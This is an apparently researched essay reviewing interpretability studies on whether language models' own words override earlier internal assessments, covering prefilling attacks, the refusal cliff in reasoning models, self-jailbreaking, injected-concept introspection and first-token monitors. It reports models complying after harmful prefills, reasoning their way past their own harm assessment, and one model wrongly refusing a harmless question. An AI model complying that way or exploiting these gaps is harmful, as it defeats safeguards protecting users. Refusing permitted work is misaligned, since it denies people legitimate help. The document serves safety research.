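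The information moves through attention heads, the parts of each attention layer that separately look up earlier positions. Armstrong ranked the heads by how much they seemed to contribute, then tested the top ten by replacing their outputs with the ones they would have had after the other answer. In the three smallest instruction-tuned models and all three base models, these ten heads reproduced the entire coupling. In the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, they reproduced only 28–40% of it, so the coupling in those models depends on many more heads.

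Training also affects whether the direction pushes towards "Yes" or "No". Armstrong moved the hidden state a fixed distance towards "Yes" along the shared direction and measured the effect on each second question. This made "Yes" less likely for none of the questions in the base version of Mistral-7B, but for 49% of them in the instruction-tuned version. The share also rose in the other two pairs of models, from 0% to 14% in Qwen3-4B and from 21% to 43% in Qwen2.5-7B. The sign of a coupling depended mainly on how the second question responded to the direction, and hardly at all on how strongly the first answer had written that direction into the hidden state.

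Changing the system prompt reversed the effect in one model. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had a positive coupling on 12% of pairs under the survey prompt and on 81% when the prompt described it as a helpful assistant. The questions and the logical relations between them were the same, so a tendency to keep its opinions consistent can't be the whole explanation. In the five other models Armstrong compared, the share of positive couplings changed by less than 20 percentage points.

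### What forced answers leave out

Armstrong chose the first answers, so the models were responding to a word they might never have written. That could make the effect look smaller than it is. Khullar and colleagues found that models were most lenient towards actions they had just generated, and much less lenient, or not lenient at all, towards actions from another model or a person. The latitude experiment avoids this problem because it used Gemma's own answers, but it didn't look at hidden states.

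The questions in Armstrong's experiment are also mostly matters of opinion. If a model calls most politicians trustworthy and then calls them honest, there was no correct internal assessment for the first answer to override. The models gave one-word answers in separate turns, and Armstrong switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning. In hallucination snowballing, the wrong answer and the claims that support it usually appear in one reply. The same direction might be involved in snowballing, but the experiment doesn't test that.

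### An added influence, not an erased state

In the one-token design, the forced answer does not overwrite any earlier hidden state. Armstrong checked that the two conversations were identical before that answer, so the causal mask makes their hidden states up to that point identical too. The coupling comes entirely from the new position the forced answer adds, which later positions can attend to.

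The model also had no earlier assessment of the second question to lose, since it had not yet seen that question. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) warns against a related mistake, which it calls deferred commitment. Suppose a model is playing a guessing game and answers "7" when someone asks which number it chose. The answer doesn't show that the model had settled on 7 before the question, because the question itself produced a new internal state. Similarly, if a model's answer to a second question differs from what it would have said without the first answer, that doesn't show that it abandoned an existing judgement.

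The first answer could still weaken an earlier assessment without erasing it. Attention weights at each position add up to one, so a head that puts more weight on "Yes" must put less on everything else, including the prompt. The earlier state would be intact but contribute less to the next word. Coupling measures the answer token's total effect, so it can't separate this loss of attention from what the token itself adds. Distinguishing them would require measuring how much the model relies on the earlier positions before and after its first answer.

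### Waiting for the end of the sentence

The words a model has already written can also keep it answering the same way within a single sentence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku began to comply with a disguised harmful request, then refused at the start of the next sentence. They used a more interpretable stand-in for parts of the network, made up of features, which are units that respond to recognisable concepts. They then traced which features pushed the model towards each word.

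In the trace, the features for harmful requests were at most weakly active when Haiku began its response, and became strong only after it had restated the request in its own words. When the researchers activated the missing concept earlier, Haiku could refuse immediately. In this case, Haiku's own output seems to have produced the assessment of harm rather than overwritten an earlier one.

Haiku didn't refuse immediately after recognising the request. Just after the restatement, the chance that its next word would begin a refusal was about 5%. For the rest of that sentence, grammar and consistency with what it had already written left few openings for a refusal, so the signal that the request was harmful was present but didn't control the output. At the start of the next sentence, features that mark a new sentence combined with the harmful-request features to favour "However", which introduced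 the refusal. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes this as a tension between grammatical coherence and the model's safety mechanisms.

The same pressure can make a model continue a refusal it has started. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary findings, describes a harmless question that Haiku began to refuse. The opening words of its reply appear to have led it to finish the refusal, and it misdescribed the question as a request for something dangerous.

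This is one case in one model from 2024, and Lindsey and colleagues selected it because their method worked on it. They estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. It also doesn't explain why attention goes where it does, and the sentence boundary seems to enable the refusal largely through attention. When they suppressed the new-sentence features and let the attention patterns adjust, Haiku continued to comply. When they held the attention patterns fixed instead, it mostly refused directly, without "However".

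## Refusal signals that drop at the end of reasoning

Claude 3.5 Haiku could begin its refusal only when it reached a new sentence. In reasoning models, a few fixed tokens mark a larger boundary, between the reasoning and the final response. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in several of these models, an internal refusal signal stayed strong through most of the reasoning, then fell sharply at those tokens, just before the model complied with a harmful request.

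### Safety training and the first few tokens

The start of a response matters so much partly because of how models learn to refuse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base models they came from. They gave both versions the same harmful answers and measured how much their next-token predictions differed at each position:

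$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_v p_{\text{chat}}(v)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}.$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and is zero when the two models make identical predictions. The difference was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

A model like this can still look safe in ordinary tests. The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If training pushes the first factor to 0, the product is 0 even if the second factor is still 1. Qi and colleagues suggest that training stops at the first factor because it rarely covers answers that have already started harmfully. People don't naturally write example responses that start harmfully and then refuse. In reinforcement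 learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for training to penalise.

Changing the opening of a reply could make harmful responses less or more common. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the test requests, but only 2.1% when its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The chat model normally gave none, but it gave harmful responses 42.1% of the time when the researchers started its reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when they used 40 tokens.

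To fix this, they trained the chat model on 256 examples of recovering from a bad start. In half the training draws, the response began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched abruptly to a refusal. In the other half, it refused immediately. The rate of harmful responses fell from 42.1% to 2.8% after a five-token harmful opening and from 57.0% to 4.5% after a 40-token one, with little loss of general helpfulness. Further training on harmful examples could still undo the model's safety.

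Later work has tried to explain the problem and extend the remedy. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the problem to long prefixes nearly determining what follows, so a model can follow its safety training at the first positions but behave like its base version at later ones. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of a response 2.7 times as much as standard preference training did. But Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that models trained with the recovery method refused only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens of harmful text. *AdvChain* (2025) applies the same method to reasoning models, training them on flawed reasoning that is then corrected.

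### The cliff

Yin and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish refusal from compliance, using the hidden state at the last token that closes the reasoning. This hidden state produces the first word of the final response. The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer, fitted to 256 examples of refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. Its accuracy on held-out examples was over 95%. The researchers then applied it unchanged at every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

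In poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose gradually, levelled off and then dropped abruptly at the closing tokens. These models included R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1. Their scores levelled off about as high as those of well-aligned models from the same families. Models that did well on safety tests, including versions of Phi and Qwen3, showed little or no drop, and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

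To test whether the reasoning contributed to the drop, Yin and colleagues cut it short and inserted the closing tokens early. The drop became smaller and the models refused more often. The closing tokens were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the earlier text, which can affect those tokens only through attention.

The researchers therefore ran the probe separately on what each attention head added to the hidden state at the cliff. A small share of the heads pushed strongly against refusal. Switching off the top 10% more than doubled the refusal score, and switching off 3% brought harmful responses below 10%. Without intervention, the two R1-Distill models gave harmful responses to between 19% and 38% of requests, depending on the test. The paper is unclear about whether the percentages of heads switched off are of all heads or only of the suppressing ones.

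The refusal score holds steady through most of the reasoning, then falls within a few tokens. If the model's words were gradually overwriting its assessment, the score should decline as the text builds up. The sudden drop fits an assessment that is present but not acted on. The model's own words still affect whether it refuses, since cutting the reasoning short led to more refusals. They seem to give the final position something else to attend to, while the earlier states remain in the cache.

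### Repair with 700 examples

If these models already recognise harmful requests, a little training might be enough to make them refuse. Yin and colleagues scored each of 40,000 safety-training examples by how far the refusal score fell from its plateau to the end of the reasoning. They then trained the two R1-Distill models on the 700 examples with the largest drops, about 1.7% of the data.

| Harmful responses (%) | Llama-8B, JailbreakBench | Qwen-7B, JailbreakBench | Llama-8B, WildJailbreak | Qwen-7B, WildJailbreak |
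|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| All 40,000 examples | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| About 5,600 chosen by a language model | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| 700 with the largest drops | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Training on the small set worked almost as well as training on the full set and reduced general ability less. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about one point, compared with two or more points with the full set.

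It is less clear that choosing examples by refusal cliff helped, because the comparison doesn't include 700 examples chosen at random. Other small datasets also work well. In *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), training R1-Distill-Llama-8B on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples not selected by refusal cliff, cut the rate of harmful responses on another benchmark from 37.3% to 0.3%.

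Yin and colleagues also don't report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests. This matters because safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests more often as well as harmful ones. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained Qwen3-8B on STAR-1 and tested it on difficult prompts. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 86.9% to 41.0%, but refusals of harmless ones rose from 6.0% to 45.5%.

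### Does the probe misread the closing tokens?

The probe was trained on the last closing token, so its low score at the end is more trustworthy than the plateau before it, which depends on the probe transferring to other tokens. If the cliff is an artifact of how different the closing tokens are from ordinary prose, the error is more likely in the plateau than in the final score.

The training examples also make the plateau harder to interpret. Every refusal in them answered a harmful request and every compliant answer a harmless one, so the probe could have learned to detect dangerous topics instead of upcoming refusals. At the last closing token, it must be detecting more than the topic, because it gives low scores to harmful requests that the model goes on to answer. During the reasoning, however, it might be detecting only the topic. In that case, the model recognised the danger but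 may never have been going to refuse, since harmfulness and refusal can have separate internal signals. The model would still have made an assessment of harm that it didn't act on, but it would be wrong to claim that it suppressed an intention to refuse.

Yin and colleagues point out that harmless prompts end with the same closing tokens and show no cliff. This is weak evidence that the tokens don't force a low score by themselves, since scores on harmless prompts are already low and have little room to fall. The well-aligned models provide better evidence, because their scores stay high at the closing tokens on harmful prompts.

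Template tokens can be unusually informative. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues inserted the tokens that normally open a model's turn into the middle of its response. Probes trained on the hidden states at those tokens distinguished harmful from harmless text with over 99.5% accuracy, well above the accuracy of probes on the last word the model had written. The experiment used different template tokens and newly trained probes, so it doesn't directly validate the cliff.

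The head ablation answers part of the objection, because it changed what the models wrote as well as the probe's score. If the low score at the end were only a misreading, removing heads chosen with that score would be unlikely to make the models safer. However, the researchers describe no comparison with randomly chosen heads, and a damaged model might also give fewer harmful answers. They adjusted for changes in the size of the heads' output and acknowledge that removing many heads can make a model's text collapse. The ablation also appears to act at every position, so it may have changed the reasoning itself. The result is good evidence that some of these heads contribute to compliance, but it doesn't establish what the plateau represents.

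A single linear direction may also miss part of the refusal process. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) removed a refusal direction from four reasoning models. The models complied with more harmful requests, but the method worked less reliably than it does on ordinary chat models. It also typically reduced scores on harmless reasoning tasks by 5–30%.

### Other ways of reading the same models

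Ri and colleagues avoided transferring a probe. They sorted responses by whether the model finally refused or complied, then measured the separation between the two groups' hidden states at each of 100 points along the reasoning:

$$J(t) = \frac{\lVert \mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t) \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W(t)}.$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\mu_C$ are the average hidden states for refusals and compliant responses, and the denominator is the total variation within the groups. In nine models, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the separation was high at the first token of the reasoning, lower in the middle and high again at the end.

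A cliff and a rise can occur together at the end of reasoning. Suppose half of the responses to harmful requests end in refusal and half in compliance, and both groups have a refusal score of 0.8 in the middle of the reasoning. At the end, the refusals score 0.9 and the compliant responses 0.2. The average has dropped from 0.8 to 0.55, while the gap between the groups has grown from 0 to 0.7. Yin and colleagues plotted something like the average, and Ri and colleagues measured the gap.

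Yang and colleagues used a third method and found the drop at the start of the reasoning instead of the end. They took refusal directions from ordinary chat models in the same families as the R1-Distill models. The reasoning models' signal along these directions fell sharply at the first generated token. It also fell on harmless requests in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, though not much in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Chat models often open a refusal with "I'm sorry", but the vast majority of the reasoning models' responses to harmful requests opened with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the models eventually refused. The early drop may therefore partly reflect the choice of opening word.

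That opening still affects the outcome. When Yang and colleagues made the reasoning start with the word "Safety", harmful responses fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama-based model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the Qwen-based one. Researchers can't tell from a curve of refusal scores when an outcome becomes settled, because where the drop appears depends on the chosen direction. To find out, they have to let the model continue from different points and see what it does.

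### Regenerating from each sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues did this with text alone. They generated five chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts and five final responses from each chain. In all four models, responses from the same chain were more alike than responses that shared only a prompt, so the reasoning influences whether the model refuses.

They then selected prompts on which some chains reliably led to refusal and others to compliance. For 32 of these prompts, they kept the first sentence of a chain, then the first two, and so on, and had the model write the rest ten times from each point. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcomes stopped varying early, often after one sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason about safety rules, the outcomes settled more gradually.

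Small differences in the first sentence could decide whether the model complied. One prompt asked for instructions on identity theft. When R1-Distill-Llama-8B started by "trying to figure out" how someone might do this, its average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1. When it started by noting that "someone is asking me" how to do it, the score was 0. The same two openings gave 1.00 and 0.13 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same teacher. The effect of the wording doesn't follow a simple rule, though. A third opening, about figuring out how to educate someone on identity theft, scored only 0.18 in the Llama-based model.

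These prompts can't show how often the first sentence is decisive, because Yamaguchi and colleagues chose them for their sensitivity to the reasoning. Ri and colleagues tested a much wider set on four models, including GPT-OSS-20B. They cut each chain of reasoning after 20% of its length and generated eight final responses. They measured disagreement among the eight as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share that were refusals. This score is 0 when all eight agree and would average 0.875 if each were a coin flip. The average was below 0.2 in every model, so most outcomes were stable by that point, although agreement doesn't prove that the full reasoning would have led to the same result.

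Alternatively, a model may change its assessment during the reasoning. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2026) describes models that recognise a harmful request and then override that judgement in later steps. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found that after training on maths or code, models may invent innocent assumptions about the user to justify complying. If these assumptions cause the compliance, the model has replaced a correct assessment with a worse one, rather than keeping the correct one and failing to use it.

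Ri and colleagues tested whether these changes affect the result. They found places where the reasoning switched between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, and generated 100 final responses from before and after each switch. Between 71% and 92% of the switches, depending on the model, had no statistically significant effect. About three quarters came when at least 95% of the responses already agreed. The outcome often seems to be settled while the model is still writing its argument, but a minority of switches did change it.

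The cliff may therefore come well after the outcome is settled. In the identity theft example, the first sentence was enough to predict compliance. The drop at the end could be the point where a probe trained to predict the next words starts to detect that outcome. But cutting the reasoning short made Yin and colleagues' models refuse more often, so the outcome can't always have been fixed at the start. Regenerating responses from successive sentences while tracking the refusal score on the same prompts would show whether the heads at the closing tokens change the outcome or carry out one that the earlier text determined.

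## Whether the earlier assessment is still available to the model

The earlier states remain in the KV cache even when a refusal score drops at the end of the reasoning, but they can affect the response only if later positions attend to them. A mathematical result addresses whether the information survives, and several recent experiments test whether changing a model's earlier states changes its later answers.

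### Different texts, different states

Some steps inside a transformer can turn different inputs into nearly the same output. Normalisation, for instance, rescales a vector, so a vector and its double come out almost identical. One might therefore expect some prompts to end in the same hidden state, with no trace left of the difference between them. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. If $r(s)$ is the final hidden state at the last token of a text $s$, then with probability one

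$$s \neq s' \implies r(s) \neq r(s').$$

A function with this property is called injective. The probability is over the network's random initial weights, and the result still holds after any finite number of ordinary training steps.

The proof treats the squared distance between the two states as a function of the network's weights $\theta$:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2.$$

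Because the network is built from very smooth operations, $h$ is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. One setting of the weights for which the two states differ is enough to rule out the first case. If the texts first differ at the third token, one such setting has an attention head that makes the last position attend almost entirely to that token. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that training can't move the weights onto the set where $h$ is zero.

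They also compared the final states of 100,000 real texts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for counting two states as identical was 0.000001. Their algorithm for recovering a text from its hidden states tries candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. It recovered all 100 prompts tested on GPT-2 Small without error, but it needs the states at every position. They leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

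*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the theorem from hidden states to output probabilities. This extension implies that, in a text-only model, even the probabilities for the fiftieth token of a response differ at least slightly between any two prompts.

Taken literally, the theorem rules out erasure. The state at the fiftieth token identifies the prompt and the response so far, and those determine every earlier hidden state, including the one that held the first assessment. But the theorem is equally true of a network with random weights, which has not learned which requests are harmful. Two states count as different under the theorem even if they differ only in the ninth decimal place, where neither a linear probe nor an attention head is likely to detect the difference. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that probes do not fail because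 information is missing. A probe's failure can still matter, because the information may be just as hard for the model's later layers to extract.

The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, and specifying one token from the model's vocabulary takes about 17 bits. Once texts are longer than roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible texts than possible states, so some texts must share a state. Nearly all of the possible texts are gibberish, however, and tests with more coarsely rounded weights also found no two texts that shared a state.

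In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues measured the gap between holding information and using it. They showed OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, perturbed its hidden states on one of them, and asked it which one. Early in training, a linear probe at the position where the model answers was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. In the finished base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. The probe was already nearly perfect early in training, so what improved was mostly the model's ability to report the location. Even in networks with random weights, a probe could find some trace of the perturbation 256 tokens later.

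### A word the model did not choose

A more direct approach is to change an earlier state, leave the text alone, and see what the model does later. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) does this with Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread". When then asked whether it had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident, the model typically and correctly called it an accident.

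In the next version, Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the model's hidden states while it read the original sentence. To get this vector, he recorded the model's internal state just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for other words. The text of the conversation did not change, but the model more often accepted "bread" as intended, and sometimes made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

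Both versions of the conversation contained the same sentence, the same "bread" and the same question, but the model answered differently. Its answer must therefore depend on something in the earlier hidden states that the text alone doesn't determine. Lindsey suggests that the model compares the word in its turn with the word its earlier states had predicted. An attention head could do this if its query represented the actual word and the stored keys represented the expected one.

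Three controls support this explanation. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the vector for the matching word reduced the model's apologies more than adding the vector for an unrelated word, so disturbing the hidden states isn't enough to explain the reduction. The matching vector did not have a similar effect when it was added only after "bread" had appeared, while the model read the follow-up question. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the vector had made it misread the text.

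The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in most of the other models. It appeared only in a range of layers around a point just past the middle of the network. The scoring was also fairly generous, since Lindsey did not count a response as an apology if the model first claimed the word as its own and then took this back.

This doesn't establish that the model remembers an intention. The added vector may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" looked reasonable when the model worked out afresh what it would have said. Lindsey describes a range of possibilities, from recomputing the answer from the raw text to reading a stored prediction, and the experiment rules out only the first, in which the hidden states don't matter. The result is relevant to overwriting under either explanation. Self-commitment would favour accepting a word in the model's own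 turn, yet the model usually rejected the planted word because something earlier didn't match.

Other reports about internal states were much less reliable. In another experiment, Lindsey told the models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one. Lindsey used only one or a few prompts per experiment, and models don't encounter injected vectors in training or normal use.

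### Concepts injected earlier in the conversation

In that experiment the injection continued while the model answered, so the model could have been responding to it directly. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ruled this out with an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They added a concept vector to the middle third of its layers while it processed the first part of a conversation, whose text was fixed in advance. They then switched the vector off and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Any effect on the answer had to come through the cached keys and values.

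When the prompt gave a plain description of the experiment, the probability of "yes", averaged over nine concepts, was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Anyone reading the model's answers would have concluded that it had not detected the injection. When the prompt also explained how later computation can draw on cached states and included the summary of Lindsey's paper, the average rose to 39.9% with an injection but only 0.8% without one.

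The cache also held information about which concept the researchers had injected. They gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of the nine concepts and looked at the probabilities it assigned to the numbers. They used mutual information to measure how much these probabilities revealed about the injected concept. It would be zero for guessing and $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits for perfect identification. It was 0.61 bits with the plain prompt, 1.05 with the explanation, and 1.66 with the best of 24 prompts. Under that best prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

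Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the hidden states of earlier layers. On injection trials, the probability of "yes" began to rise around layer 48 of 64, approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, and fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Looking only at the final logits would have underestimated how much of the signal the earlier hidden states contained.

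*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason for the late drop. It reports that some features in Gemma 3 27B promote a default answer of "no", while others that are sensitive to injected vectors suppress this default. Removing the model's refusal direction raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. The base model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, and the model could distinguish the two cases only after later training on preferred and rejected responses. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues haven't tested whether the same features cause the drop in Qwen.

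The size of the effect in Qwen depends heavily on wording, in a way that doesn't generalise. The explanation that helped Qwen lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. With Qwen, a vaguer question about whether some concept seemed salient worked best of all when the prompt included meaningless filler text. But a model could answer that question because of the concept's lingering influence, without detecting that anyone had changed anything.

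Injections barely affected Qwen's answers to factual questions with an obvious yes or no, so they don't simply make it agree. On questions that often confuse models, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points. Some of the 39.9% may therefore come from a more general effect on answers the model is unsure of.

### Detecting a change without knowing what changed

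Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect an anomaly without having access to its content. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%.

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the model had partial access to the concept, its wrong guesses should sometimes be related words, such as "river" when the concept was "ocean". When the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as when it continued, but mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in the later layers. This suggests that many of the correct guesses came from the vector steering the model's words as it wrote.

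Even the detections should be interpreted with caution. At one setting, an injection led Qwen to say that it could feel its hands in 29% of trials, and to agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3% of coherent trials. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims at that setting, but at many other layers it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

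Lederman and Mahowald accept that the cache in the Qwen-32B experiment retained information about the concept. They object that an effect can persist without the model recognising it, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues concede this. The objection matters more for claims about introspection than for whether an earlier assessment is still available. A stored sign that a request is harmful could make a refusal more likely even if the model could never report it.

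Whether the later computation can use the content does matter, because a bare signal that something is odd wouldn't be enough to determine whether a model should refuse a request, correct a sum or admit that a photograph is too blurry. In Lindsey's prefilling experiment, a vector for the planted word had more effect than a vector for another word, so some part of the network must have matched the content of the earlier state with the word in the model's turn. That makes it stronger evidence on this point than his experiment with injected thoughts. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma detects and identifies injected concepts through largely separate mechanisms, so poor performance at naming a concept doesn't show that its content is unavailable for every other purpose.

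### Altered text in the model's own turn

All of these experiments rely on artificial vectors. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, covers the simpler case of changing only the text. The researchers started with harmless preferences, such as whether a model would choose indie games or blockbusters, and kept only questions that the model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, the opening of its answer or an earlier turn of the conversation.

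A model counted as detecting the change if it answered "not me" when asked whether it had written the text, and as resisting the change if its final choice moved away from the planted one. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of the planted texts, depending on where they were, and never answered "not me" about text it had written. When the planted text was in its reasoning, it detected 35% and resisted 49%.

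| Claude Opus 4.5, by location of planted text | Detected but went along | Resisted but did not detect |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

The model often returned to its usual preference without identifying the planted reasoning as foreign, and sometimes identified it but followed it anyway. Rewriting the reasoning in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to detect it but had little consistent effect on whether they resisted it. Resistance depended mainly on whether the reasoning argued against the model's preference.

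Neither result requires the model to use its earlier states. A clash of style is visible in the text, and the original question is still in the conversation, so the model can work out its preference again. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues did not examine hidden states, and they say they can't identify the mechanism. Their results show that a planted opening often fails to replace a stable preference, even in a model that doesn't flag the opening as planted.

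Evidence of detection was less convincing in realistic settings. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of planted transcripts in which the assistant behaved badly, but the test included no comparable transcripts that it had written, so how often it would wrongly disown its own is unknown. In some coding transcripts, it noticed hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful coding work. When asked only to continue a conversation with a replaced turn, models rarely mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

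If models recognise planted text, that is another reason experiments with planted answers, such as Armstrong's, may understate self-commitment. The effect is probably small for the open models Armstrong used, since only four of the eight models in the preference experiment detected planted text better than chance.

### Asking about a choice that was never made

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Yakov Shkolnikov tested for deferred commitment, the mistake of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice. He showed ten numbered options to two recent open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, told them to choose one secretly, and had them reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten.

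The models could not have made a particular choice before the question, because every run had the same text up to that point and therefore the same hidden states. The runs differed only once the software sampled the final answer. The models did retain a choice reliably once it was in the conversation. When Shkolnikov put a secret choice there beforehand, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. They also stuck to a sampled answer in about 99% of cases after it was added to the conversation.

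The same caution applies when Claude says it meant to write "bread". The statement is false, since Lindsey supplied the word, and Claude made up the reason it gives. But the statement changed when Lindsey altered an earlier state, and that change is evidence that a report alone could not have provided. Similarly, if a model finishes a wrong answer and then says it had doubts from the start, the doubts may have come from rereading the answer.

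The argument about identical runs doesn't apply to most of the assessments in the probing experiments. A secret choice has to differ from run to run, but a judgement that a question is unanswerable can be the same every time because the prompt determines it. To test whether the model still uses such a judgement fifty tokens into its response, researchers could replace the stored keys and values that carry it, leave the existing text unchanged, and see whether the rest of the response changes. The injection experiments show that such a test is feasible, although they used concepts such as bread and programming rather than a model's own judgement that a request is harmful or an answer wrong.

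## Monitors that read once, before or at the first token

Even if a model stops using its first assessment once it starts writing, a separate monitor can read that assessment before the response begins. The model already computes hidden states for the prompt, so scoring one of them with a small classifier adds very little computation. If the score is high, the software can block the response before the user sees any of it. The response can't influence the score, and the monitor avoids the decline that *The First to Know* reported after LLaVA's first token.

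A monitor that reads only once, before or at the first token, can also miss an assessment that forms later. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for harmful requests became strong only after the model had restated a disguised request in its own words.

### Predicting whether a program will work

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 wrote programs for 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with automatic tests. About 40% of the first attempts passed. A linear probe on the last prompt token predicted, with an AUROC of 0.881, which ones would pass.

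Some of that comes from the length of the task description, which alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. To remove the effect of length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line predicting each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from prompt length, subtracted the predictions, and trained the probe on what was left. The AUROC fell only to 0.842.

Besides length, the difficulty or wording of the tasks could also explain the result. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and Di Cicco doesn't report how well their difficulty or wording would predict success. In David's experiment on maths problems, difficulty alone gave an AUROC of about 0.77. Each attempt also had a limit of 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly be predicting which programs would be too long to finish.

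Whether an early reading adds anything to the question text seems to depend on the model. On Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei found that a probe predicted correct answers almost no better than a text-based classifier. On Llama 3.2 3B, the same kind of probe beat the best text-based classifier by 21 to 25 percentage points on two sets of trivia questions. It also kept about 81% of its advantage over majority-class guessing when Kazei applied it to a different set of questions without retraining. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the probe did little better on the larger Qwen3-4B than on Qwen3-1.7B. Llama 3's training included a stage that taught it to decline questions it would otherwise get confidently wrong, which may have made it easier for a probe to detect whether the model would answer correctly.

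### Ten answers, one score

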